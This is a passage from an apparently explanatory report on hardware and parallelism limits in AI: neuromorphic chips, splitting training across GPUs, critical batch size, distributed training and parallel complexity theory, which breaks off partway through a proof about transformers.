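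A more recent simulation modelled individual cells in detail. In 2025, a team including the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with nearly 160,000 processors. The model had about nine million neurons, each with its branches, and 26 billion synapses. Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

Moravec's argument implies that a program that doesn't imitate neurons might avoid this overhead. But the overhead shows how badly general-purpose machines handle communication like the brain's, and engineers have designed chips specifically for it.

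### Chips that copy the brain

Neuromorphic chips imitate neural tissue, usually by placing memory beside each processing unit and sending messages as spikes. SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, has 152 small processors, each with 128 kilobytes of memory. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one chip can simulate over 150,000 neurons and handle more than 1.8 billion synaptic events per second.

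Its messages work differently from the Connection Machine's. A spike carries a 32-bit label for the neuron that sent it, with no list of destinations, and the whole message is 40 bits long if it carries no extra data. The router on each chip looks up the label and copies the message only where the routes to different targets split, so a spike bound for 1,000 neurons doesn't have to be sent 1,000 separate times. Processors can also change their voltage and clock speed to suit their workload, and the chip's baseline power is under a quarter of a watt.

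A full-size system could have 10 million processors on about 66,000 chips. That would be enough for roughly 10 billion simple neurons, about a ninth of the number in a human brain.

SpiNNaker2 has no clear advantage in plain arithmetic. It can multiply matrices at up to 2.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. The ratings for NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra work out at about 1.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, and 16-bit operations are more demanding. Part of the reason is that SpiNNaker2 uses a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations behind NVIDIA's. Its energy savings have to come from doing fewer operations and moving less data.

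Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 cores that simulate neurons and store the strengths of their connections. All the cores still synchronize at the end of each time step. The largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips, 1.15 billion neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. It went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. Intel rated its peak efficiency at more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, but that figure doesn't show how it compares with a GPU on the same task.

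IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside its 256 cores but uses no spikes. It runs ordinary neural networks with low-precision numbers and stores all their weights in 224 megabytes of on-chip memory. Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM reported in *Science* in 2023 that it recognised 25 times as many images per joule as NVIDIA's V100, a GPU made with a similar 12-nanometre process. Such a large gain without spikes suggests that where a chip keeps its memory matters more than whether it communicates in spikes.

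### One input at a time

The largest reported gains come from small networks that process one input at a time. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 ran each step of a simulation 100 to 1,000 times faster than a consumer GPU. It used less than a millijoule for the whole run, against 15 joules or more for the GPU. But getting data on and off the chip took 10 to 100 times more energy than on the ordinary machines. A robot that keeps the chip running continuously might avoid much of that energy use, but a user who sends it one short job at a time would not.

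GPUs waste most of their capacity when they run small networks on one input at a time. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) compares Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA GPU module, on recognising spoken digits. At every time step, the Jetson had to start three programs on its GPU, each taking about 10 microseconds however small the network was. When it processed many recordings together, it used as little as a twentieth of the energy per recording, but each answer took longer to arrive.

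Some tasks can't wait for inputs to be collected into batches. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) tested the same two chips on removing noise from live audio, where a new piece of sound arrives every 8 milliseconds. When both chips processed the pieces one by one, Loihi 2 used about a thirtieth of the Jetson's energy. When the Jetson collected ten pieces first, it used only about three times as much energy as Loihi 2, but the wait rose to as much as 80 milliseconds, and the limit is 8. The comparison favoured Loihi 2 because its program used 8-bit weights, while the Jetson's used 32-bit numbers.

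### Language models on neuromorphic chips

Generating one text at a time should suit these chips, since it leaves most of a GPU idle. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the Loihi 2 chip. Each weight is zero, a fixed value or the negative of that value, so the chip can apply the weights by adding, subtracting or skipping inputs instead of multiplying. About 35% of the weights are zero. Like Mamba, the model keeps a running summary of the text, so it doesn't slow down as the text gets longer.

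The table's Loihi 2 results for this model are estimates from a preliminary version. The Jetson ran transformers of similar size, and the H100, a large data-centre GPU, ran both a transformer and the Loihi model.

| Chip and task | Result | GPU result |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker2, generating trajectories (*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*) | 0.3–0.8 mJ per run, without data transfer | 15–18 J, consumer GPU |
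| Loihi 2, cleaning live audio (*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity*) | 1.1 mJ per piece | Jetson: 36.5 mJ, or 3.7 mJ in groups of ten |
| Loihi 2, writing one text (Abreu and colleagues) | 41.5 tokens/s; 0.4 J per token | Jetson: 13–15 tokens/s, 0.7–1.2 J; H100: 13–23 tokens/s, 5.5–10 J |
| Loihi 2, reading one text of 16,000 tokens (Abreu and colleagues) | 6,632 tokens/s; 3.7 mJ per token | H100, same model: 84,600 tokens/s, 0.9 mJ |
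| NorthPole, recognising images (Modha and colleagues) | 25 times as many images per joule | V100 |

Loihi 2 did better than the far more powerful H100 at writing text but worse at reading it, because the H100 can process many tokens of an existing text at once. Serving many people at once helps the H100 in much the same way. It drew only about 135 watts while writing a single text. If it ran at its 700-watt limit and each text still grew at the same pace, it would use about half a joule per token when writing 100 texts at once and a tenth of a joule when writing 500, a quarter of the estimate for Loihi 2. A company that serves thousands of people at once therefore has less to gain from neuromorphic chips than someone who wants a private assistant on a phone.

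The models also differed in quality. On a set of standard language tests, the Loihi model averaged 39.6%, against 51.1% for Qwen, one of the transformers that ran on the Jetson. Qwen has about a third more weights, but that can't explain much of the gap. Better training probably explains most of it, and a better-trained model of the Loihi type might score as well as Qwen.

In 2024 IBM reported running a larger language model, with 3 billion weights, on 16 NorthPole chips that drew 672 watts. The system produced 28,356 tokens per second in total, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user. Compared with GPUs at their fastest response times, NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule. This is stronger evidence than the Loihi estimate because the system served many users at once. But IBM chose the comparison that suits its chip best, because at those response times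 a GPU cannot use the large batches that make it efficient.

### Why GPUs still do the training

Training lacks the conditions in which neuromorphic chips do best, because no single example needs an immediate answer, so a GPU can process examples in large batches.

Training also takes more memory than inference. Back-propagation normally has to keep every layer's output until the backward pass has used it, and most training programs store extra numbers for each weight. On-chip memory beside the processors is fast but scarce. Matching the 288 gigabytes attached to one Blackwell Ultra would take nearly 1,300 NorthPole chips. SpiNNaker2 can use up to 8 gigabytes of off-chip memory, but fetching data from it takes more time and energy.

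Low precision is another difficulty. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and training often changes a weight by much less than the gap between adjacent values, so ordinary rounding would discard the change. SpiNNaker2 has circuits that round up or down at random, which preserves small changes on average. NorthPole's designers built it only for inference.

Spikes also make it harder to train a network with back-propagation, which uses the change in error that a slight change in each weight would cause. A slight change in a weight usually leaves the number of spikes the same and occasionally adds or removes a whole one, so the change in error is zero almost everywhere, with sudden jumps in between. Researchers replace the jumps with a smooth curve, or calculate how the timing of the spikes shifts, as the Eventprop method does. Even then, they usually train the network on a GPU and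 move it to the neuromorphic chip afterwards.

Spiking networks start at a disadvantage because they gain little from GPUs, much as in Hooker's hardware lottery. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking language model with a GPT-2 transformer of about the same size on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. The transformer generated 91.5 tokens per second and the spiking model 22.8. Moving from an ordinary processor to the GPU made the transformer 3.7 times faster but the spiking model only 1.15 times, because the spiking model updates its neurons' voltages in sequence and makes little use of large matrix multiplications. Researchers who have to develop a model on GPUs therefore have good reason to choose the transformer.

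Scholze and colleagues think mainstream AI is becoming more brain-like anyway, through models with very many small experts and models that keep a running summary of their input. They argue that GPUs handle such fine-grained, irregular work badly. But designers have so far tended to reshape these methods to fit GPUs, as when they rebuilt Mamba around matrix multiplication. Each success reduces the reason to switch to a different chip.

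## How far can training be spread over more chips before communication limits it?

Developers have spread single training runs over about 100,000 GPUs, and communication has not yet stopped them from adding more. In the best-known forecast, from 2024, GPUs start to lose efficiency in runs about twenty times larger than the biggest run whose size has been publicly estimated, and there is a hard limit at runs about a thousand times larger still. Both figures depend on how much data a network can usefully learn from before each change to its weights, and newer measurements suggest that the forecast underestimated this amount.

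A single GPU cannot hold a large model during training. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an NVIDIA report, calculates the memory needed for Llama 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. The weights take about 810 gigabytes, and the other numbers stored during training bring the total to nearly 13 terabytes, 45 times the memory of a Blackwell Ultra GPU. Meta trained the model on around 16,000 GPUs for around two months, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article from the research institute Epoch AI. A single GPU would also have needed more than 2,600 years to do the same work.

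### Four ways to divide the work

In each step of training, back-propagation takes a batch of examples forwards and then backwards through the layers. This produces the gradient, a list of how much the error would change with each weight. The optimiser then adjusts the weights. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide this work among GPUs.

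In data parallelism, as on Warp, each GPU or group of GPUs has a full copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The copies can work independently until each has computed its gradient. They must then add their gradients so that every copy makes the same change to its weights. This happens only once per step, but each gradient contains a number for every weight in the model.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across GPUs, so each GPU holds a piece of every weight matrix and calculates only part of each result. The GPUs have to combine their parts after every one or two matrix multiplications, in both the forward and backward passes. No other method requires communication as often, so engineers mostly keep it within a small group of GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast short-range connection.

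Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different set of layers. A GPU sends the output of its last layer to the next GPU in line, which takes only a few thousand numbers per token. The difficulty is idle time, since the last GPU has nothing to do until the first examples reach it. Engineers therefore cut the batch into *m* smaller pieces and send them through one after another. With *n* GPUs in line, the last one waits for *n* − 1 turns and then works for *m*, so

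idle share = (*n* − 1) / (*n* − 1 + *m*).

With 16 GPUs and an uncut batch, each GPU is idle 94% of the time. Cutting the batch into 64 pieces reduces this to 19%. A newer schedule removes the remaining idle time by splitting the backward pass into two jobs. GPUs first calculate the signals that earlier layers need for their own backward pass. They calculate the weights' gradients later, when they would otherwise be idle. This takes about twice the memory.

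Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by putting its small sub-networks, called experts, on different GPUs. Each layer with experts then has to send every token to the experts chosen for it and send the results back. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes a European model with 384 experts that uses eight for each token and represents a token by 6,144 numbers. If all eight experts are on other GPUs, sending the token out and returning the results moves 98,304 numbers, compared with 6,144 per token at each boundary between GPUs in a pipeline.

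Communication is particularly hard to overlap with computation in mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. It needs enough GPUs to hold all the weights, but each GPU has little arithmetic to do while data is in transit. NVIDIA's engineers report that traffic to and from the experts can take up to 60% of training time without optimisation.

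Large runs combine several of these methods, because splitting the work a few times in each direction requires moving less data than splitting it many times in one. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices involves 4,096³ multiplications, which can be pictured as a cube. If 64 GPUs each take a thin slab, each has to handle about 17.3 million matrix entries. If each takes a smaller cube instead, it handles 3.1 million for the same amount of arithmetic. Leitl's blocks of cells kept communication low for the same reason, since a cube has little surface for its volume. Training the language model Falcon-180B took 4,096 GPUs, which ran 64 copies of the model, each divided into eight pipeline stages and eight slices per layer.

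### Adding up the gradient

Suppose that *N* GPUs have each calculated a gradient for the same weight, and all of them need the total. Each message carries one number, which can be the sum of everything its sender has so far. No GPU can have the total until each of the other *N* − 1 has sent at least one message. After those *N* − 1 messages, at most one GPU has the total, and the remaining *N* − 1 must each receive at least one more. That makes at least 2(*N* − 1) messages, so on average each GPU receives

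2(*N* − 1) / *N* numbers per weight.

GPUs can reach this minimum by dividing the additions among themselves. Suppose four GPUs hold copies of a model with a million weights, and each adds up the gradients for a quarter of the weights. Each GPU receives the other three GPUs' gradients for its quarter, which is 750,000 numbers, and adds them to its own. It then receives the other three finished quarters, which is another 750,000. The total is 1.5 million numbers, or 1.5 per weight, which matches the formula. With 1,000 GPUs the figure is 1.998, and it stays below 2 however many GPUs are used. Switches that do some of the adding inside the network can roughly halve it.

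Adding more copies of a model therefore barely increases the data each GPU receives. What shrinks is the time available for receiving it. *Dion3* (2026) includes a case study of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with 1.1 trillion weights. It assumes 2,048 H100s, with 256 of them holding each copy, so there are eight copies. Each GPU has a 400-gigabit link to the rest of the cluster, which carries 50 gigabytes per second. If the weights are spread evenly and each gradient takes two bytes, then

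weights per GPU = 1.1 trillion / 256 ≈ 4.3 billion,

data received = 4.3 billion × (2 × 7/8) × 2 bytes ≈ 15 GB,

time = 15 GB / 50 GB/s ≈ 0.3 seconds.

The whole step takes an estimated 15.9 seconds because the batch is so large, at 67 million tokens. The exchange takes only 2% of that time, and the GPUs can do much of it while they are still calculating.

Now suppose the developer adds GPUs and keeps the batch the same. On 16,384 GPUs, the arithmetic takes about 2 seconds and the exchange takes 0.34. On 131,072 GPUs, the arithmetic takes 0.25 seconds and the exchange still takes 0.34, so the GPUs have to wait for data however well the two overlap. With a batch of 4 million tokens, a more usual size a few years ago, the GPUs would have to wait even if there were only 8,192 of them. A larger batch solves the problem by giving each GPU more to do between exchanges, but only if the neural network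 can learn from the extra data.

### Two chains that stay serial

Training has two chains of steps that must run in order. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each update needs the weights from the previous update. A pipeline keeps GPUs busy by working on several pieces of a batch at once, but every piece still goes through all the layers in turn. By Amdahl's law, these chains set a minimum training time, however many GPUs are used.

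The minimum time depends on latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications on an A100 and found that even tiny ones took about 4.5 microseconds. Sending results to other GPUs adds a similar delay, so they allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication and transfer. A typical multiplication in current training takes 1 to 10 milliseconds on one GPU, so this delay is negligible today. It would matter if developers divided the work so finely that each multiplication took only a few microseconds.

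Developers can do little to change the number of layers once they have chosen a design. They can reduce the number of updates, up to a point, by using more data for each one.

### The critical batch size

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient that all possible data would give. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch improves each update enough to nearly halve the number needed. Once the batch is large enough to give an accurate estimate, doubling it again wastes computation. The critical batch size is the point beyond which enlarging the batch barely reduces the number of updates.

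Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for this in 2018. If *b* is the number of tokens in the batch, one update reduces the error by

Δ*L* = Δ*L*max / (1 + *b*noise/*b*),

where Δ*L*max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch and *b*noise measures the noise in the gradient. A batch a tenth the size of *b*noise gives 9% of the maximum improvement, and doubling it gives 17%. A batch ten times *b*noise gives 91%, and doubling that gives only 95%. McCandlish and colleagues set the critical batch size equal to *b*noise, where an update achieves half the maximum.

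Critical batch size increases during training, because a better model makes subtler errors and needs more examples to reveal them. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured it directly and found a similar pattern in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They then trained the smaller model with a batch size that started small and grew. It ended slightly better than the original with 43% fewer updates, which shortens the serial chain by the same proportion without new hardware.

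In McCandlish's formula, smaller batches always improve the model more per token. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that this no longer holds, and that training now needs the least data at some intermediate batch size. But the best size in that account also rises as the model improves, so developers would still have reason to use larger batches later in a run.

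### The 2024 forecast

In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph included these constraints in a simulation to find out how large a training run could get, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). For each size, they tried different ways of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that could finish in three months.

They assumed H100-class chips that never break down, in groups of eight, with NVLink inside each group and slower InfiniBand links between groups. They also assumed 20 training tokens per weight, following a 2022 rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. Their most uncertain assumption was that the critical batch size grows only as the sixth root of the total computing, so a run using a million times more computing could use a batch only ten times larger.

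On these assumptions, GPUs start to lose efficiency in training runs of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set this threshold at the point where utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that training uses, falls below 80% of what one GPU can sustain alone. A larger run in the same three months needs more GPUs, but the batch and the matrices grow more slowly than the number of GPUs. Each GPU therefore gets smaller pieces to multiply and spends more of its time moving data. For 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 needs matrices of roughly 900 by 900 to avoid waiting for its own memory. The older A100 does slightly better in the simulation, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic improved more than its connections.

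Faster connections between groups would allow efficient runs up to about 10^30 FLOP, where latency starts to cause trouble. Somewhere above 10^31, a three-month run becomes impossible at any price. Epoch AI's article gives a simple version of the calculation for a model with 120 blocks of layers. Each block has two matrix multiplications in a row on the way forward and two on the way back, so an update takes at least

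4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds.

Three months has room for about 1.8 billion such updates. At 4 million tokens each, the model could learn from 7.2 quadrillion tokens, which is enough for 360 trillion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, so the largest possible run is

6 × (3.6 × 10^14) × (7.2 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP,

or about 2 × 10^31 with Epoch AI's rounding.

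Better hardware, larger batches, and models with fewer but wider layers can all raise the communication limit. The hardware needs both higher bandwidth and lower latency, since neither helps very much alone. The table gives simulated limits for models that use all their weights for every token.

| Change from the basic forecast | Run size at which efficiency falls |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
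| All latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| NVLink speeds between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both of these | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Batch grows as the 0.47 power of training tokens | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Batch grows as the 0.33 power of total computing | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

Some of these figures are above the 2 × 10^31 limit because lower latency or larger batches also raise that limit. The range from 10^28 to 10^33 is too wide to predict the size of the largest possible run well, but the forecast is useful for showing what limits it. In the simplified formulas, the limit rises with the square of both batch size and duration, so tripling either allows a run nine times larger. The forecast assumes three months, and Epoch AI estimates that runs of up to about nine months can make economic sense. Cost may limit training before communication does. At rental prices from September 2024, a run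 of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

No known training run has been large enough to test this forecast. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, as Our World in Data reported in December 2026. That is about a twentieth of the level at which communication is forecast to become a problem. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so the true record could be higher. McCandlish, now at Anthropic, said in the same month that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The largest ones may have taken more.

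The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year. If the largest training run grows at that rate, it will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2028, about a year later than Epoch AI expected in 2024. The hardware may be ready sooner. Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027 (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). *Compute-intensive models* estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so three months at that site would come to about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP.

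Reported utilisation is already low in much smaller runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% of peak on NVIDIA's B300 during steady training, and 18% when warm-up after restarts is included. Simpson's European team trained its model on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany whose links between groups of GPUs carry only 25 gigabytes per second per GPU. The team raised throughput from 90 tokens per second on each GPU in its first attempt to about 1,300, partly by removing most of the optimiser's communication. At six operations per active weight, utilisation rose from under 2% of the chip's 16-bit peak to about a quarter.

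The forecast concerns efficiency lost as a run gets larger, so these figures don't confirm it. Small experts, restarts and unsuitable software can waste most of a chip's capacity at any scale. JUPITER's gain, for example, came on 384 GPUs with the same model. The figures do suggest that the simulation was optimistic about mixture-of-experts models, since it sent each token to only one expert and assumed that the load was equal across experts.

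Connections between GPUs have improved since the H100. *LatentMoE* (2026) describes GB200 systems in which 64 GPUs share NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, so tokens can travel between experts without using the slower network. This is a step towards the table's third row, but a run on 100,000 GPUs would still have to connect well over a thousand such groups. The B300's peak 16-bit arithmetic speed is also more than twice the H100's, so its links have to carry more than twice as much data per second to keep the same balance between arithmetic and communication.

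The evidence on batch size is more encouraging. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and quotes an earlier result of

critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47.

Epoch AI gives the same exponent with a coefficient of 17.75. For 15 trillion tokens, these formulas give 28 to 36 million tokens per update, seven to nine times the 4 million in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified calculation. Because the size of the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size, that run would be roughly 50 to 80 times larger. The formula comes from a model with 302 million weights, so applying it to the largest models is a big extrapolation, although researchers have found that model size makes little difference. Developers do train with very large batches, such as Kimi K2's 67 million tokens. That batch may exceed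 the critical size, in which case the developers accepted some wasted computing to finish sooner.

### Training at distant sites

A developer may not have enough power or space for all its GPUs in one place. Ordinary data parallelism works badly over long distances because the sites would have to exchange gradients at every step. If four sites trained a model with 12 billion weights, using two bytes per number, each site would receive 36 gigabytes per exchange, which would take 144 seconds over a 2-gigabit-per-second link.

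DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces how often sites need to exchange data. Each site, or "island", starts with the same weights and trains separately on its own data for many steps. The islands then combine their weight changes into one larger update and start again from the result. Doing this every 500 steps instead of after every step cuts average traffic 500-fold.

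But the islands' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and combining their changes doesn't give the same result as training together. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), the method can match or beat ordinary data parallelism with a few islands. With more islands or longer gaps between exchanges, the model is worse for the same amount of computing. Each island must also take its own training steps one after another, so exchanging less often saves bandwidth but doesn't let those steps run in parallel.

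Later versions reduce the time islands spend waiting. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) overlaps communication with training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) allows the islands' weights to differ slightly after an exchange. In its experiments, this kept GPUs busier and gave results that were comparable to DiLoCo's or nearly identical. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is designed to keep a run going when some hardware fails.

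One of the largest published runs of this type used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the run needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training and matched the quality of training at a single site. Llama 405B has more than thirty times as many weights, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) therefore used simulation to estimate the overhead for the largest models, and found little except with many islands, limited memory and slow links. Companies may have used such methods for leading models without saying so.

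### Waiting for long tasks

Reinforcement learning adds a delay that faster links can't remove. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the optimiser makes whatever led to success more likely. Each attempt is a long sequence of steps that must run in order, because the model writes one token at a time and may have to wait for a test to finish before continuing. More GPUs allow more attempts at once, but they don't shorten the slowest attempt.

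If each attempt takes two hours and every update waits for attempts by the latest version of the model, only 1,080 updates fit in three months. At 15.9 seconds per step, Kimi K2's ordinary training would complete about 490,000 updates in the same time.

Developers can avoid some of the waiting by letting the optimiser learn from attempts made by slightly older versions of the model. Beam's developers trained asynchronously in this way, and they reported that the speed still depended on the supply of finished attempts. Extra GPUs can increase that supply, but the attempts become more out of date if the model changes many times during each one. Developers could instead use the extra attempts to make each update more accurate, until the batch reaches its critical size.

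## Which problems cannot be solved faster by adding processors?

The most likely candidates are problems in which each step needs the result of the previous one and nobody has found a way to skip steps. Extra processors can speed up each step but do little to reduce the number of steps. Theorists have identified many such problems and shown that a fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for all of them. They have not proved that no such method exists, so most of what this theory implies for AI rests on the assumption that none does.

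### Predicting a row of cells

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, much simpler than the one Leitl wanted to build in hardware. It has a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and all the cells change together. A cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its left and right neighbours:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
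| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new values, read as a binary number, make 110. Starting from a single 1 with only 0s on either side, the first rows are:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 |

In row 3, for example, the 0 between two 1s has the pattern 101, so it becomes a 1 in row 4.

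The problem is to find the value of one cell in a distant row. A cell in row 1,000 can depend on 2,001 cells in the starting row, and the direct method updates a million cells to reach it. A parallel machine can update a whole row at once, but it still needs 1,000 rounds, one for each row. More than 1,999 processors would not help, because no row has more than 1,999 cells to update.

A bigger lookup table shortens the chain a little. Five neighbouring cells determine the middle cell two rows later, so a table with 32 entries lets the machine skip every other row. A table that advances ten rows at a time covers 21 cells, has about two million entries, and cuts the 1,000 rounds to 100. But a table for all 1,000 rows would need 2^2001 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

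Some automata have a much better shortcut. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Applying the rule twice gives the same rule at twice the distance, so a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells two places away was 1 two rows earlier. The distance can double again to four, eight and so on. A machine can therefore reach row 1,000 in six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 rows. The Mamba network uses a similar trick, with a rule whose steps a chip can merge. Nobody has found such a shortcut for Rule 110, although it looks no more complicated than Rule 90.

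### Shallow problems and P-complete problems

Complexity theorists make "no shortcut" precise by studying how the work and depth needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input, *n*. They usually picture the computation as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. The number of gates is the work, and the length of the longest path through them is the depth. The classes below all limit the number of gates to a fixed power of *n*, which rules out giant lookup tables, but they allow different depths.

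| Class | How the depth may grow | Depth for an input of a million bits |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Not at all | The same as for ten bits |
| NC1 | In proportion to log *n* | About 20, times a constant |
| NC | As a fixed power of log *n* | About 400 if the power is 2 |
| P | As a fixed power of *n* | A million if the power is 1 |

P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently, and NC ("Nick's Class", after Nick Pippenger) contains those that a parallel machine can solve in few rounds. Gates in NC have two inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if more than half of them are 1. Allowing majority gates in circuits of every depth that NC permits gives the class TC, which contains exactly the same problems as NC because two-input gates can count the 1s among *n* inputs in about log *n* rounds.

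A problem in P is P-complete if fast parallel procedures can translate every other problem in P into it. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit from its inputs and a diagram of its gates. Any efficient program can be converted into such a circuit, with a layer of gates for each time step. A method that evaluated every circuit in few rounds would therefore solve every problem in P in few rounds, and NC and P would be the same class. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, in which case no P-complete problem can be solved in few rounds.

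Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Matthew Cook had already shown that the automaton can imitate any computer program, but his simulation ran exponentially slower than the program, which was too slow to prove P-completeness. Neary and Woods removed the exponential slowdown.

P-completeness is weaker evidence that a problem must be solved serially than it sounds. It doesn't mean that a machine must compute every row in turn, as the ten-row table shows, and it would even allow a method whose number of rounds grew as the square root of the number of rows. Being in NC doesn't guarantee that a problem can be solved quickly either. An NC algorithm can take (log *n*)^5 rounds, which is about 3.2 million for an input of a million bits, and a simple serial program might need fewer steps than that.

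### Has anyone proved the assumption?

As of December 2026, nobody is known to have proved that NC differs from P, or even that TC0 differs from NC1, although AI settled many long-open questions in complexity theory that autumn. *Open No More*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), describes OpenAI's October release of solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science, fewer than 10% of those the company had tried. One result showed that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, but that doesn't separate shallow problems from deep ones.

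The closest-sounding result is VP ≠ VNP, for which Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November. It concerns two sums over a square grid of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all products formed by taking exactly one number from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products. The determinant can be computed fast, but the new proofs show that no circuit that only adds and multiplies can compute the permanent fast. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of gates must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's version has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

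This limit is on the total number of gates, and it can't settle the question of depth. Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that every circuit in VP can be rebuilt with a depth of about (log *n*)², so a small circuit in this algebraic setting can always be made shallow. NC and P differ only if some small ordinary circuits can't be. The permanent is also the wrong kind of problem for separating NC from P, since nobody knows an efficient way to compute it even on a serial machine. Circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proof doesn't imply that any ordinary classes differ, and Fortnow thinks it offers no technique for showing that they do.

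Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that a step in OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication also limits ordinary circuits for spotting duplicates in a list. The number of gates must grow at least slightly faster than the length of the list, according to WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026). Researchers had tried since the 1970s to prove even this much for a problem of this kind, which shows how much theorists have left to prove. Again, the limit is on work. The problem is shallow, because a machine with enough processors can compare every pair of entries at once.

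Widely used assumptions can also turn out to be false. Since 1999, researchers had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which put a minimum on the time needed to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. OpenAI refuted it in October with a slightly faster algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The hypothesis was more exact than NC ≠ P and so could fail in more ways, but its refutation is still a reason not to treat NC ≠ P as fact.

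### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer can solve only TC0 problems in one pass over its input. They assumed that each number inside the network has at most *c* log *n* bits, where *n* is now the number of tokens and *c* is a constant. This assumption is realistic because real models use 16 or 32 bits.

The proof starts from a lookup table. A number with *c* log *n* bits has only 2^(*c* log *n*) = *n*^*c* possible values, so a circuit of acceptable size can store the answer for each one, and it needs only three layers of gates to look the answer up. The circuit then imitates a transformer layer as follows:

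1. It scores how relevant each token is to each other token, for all pairs at once (3 layers of gates).
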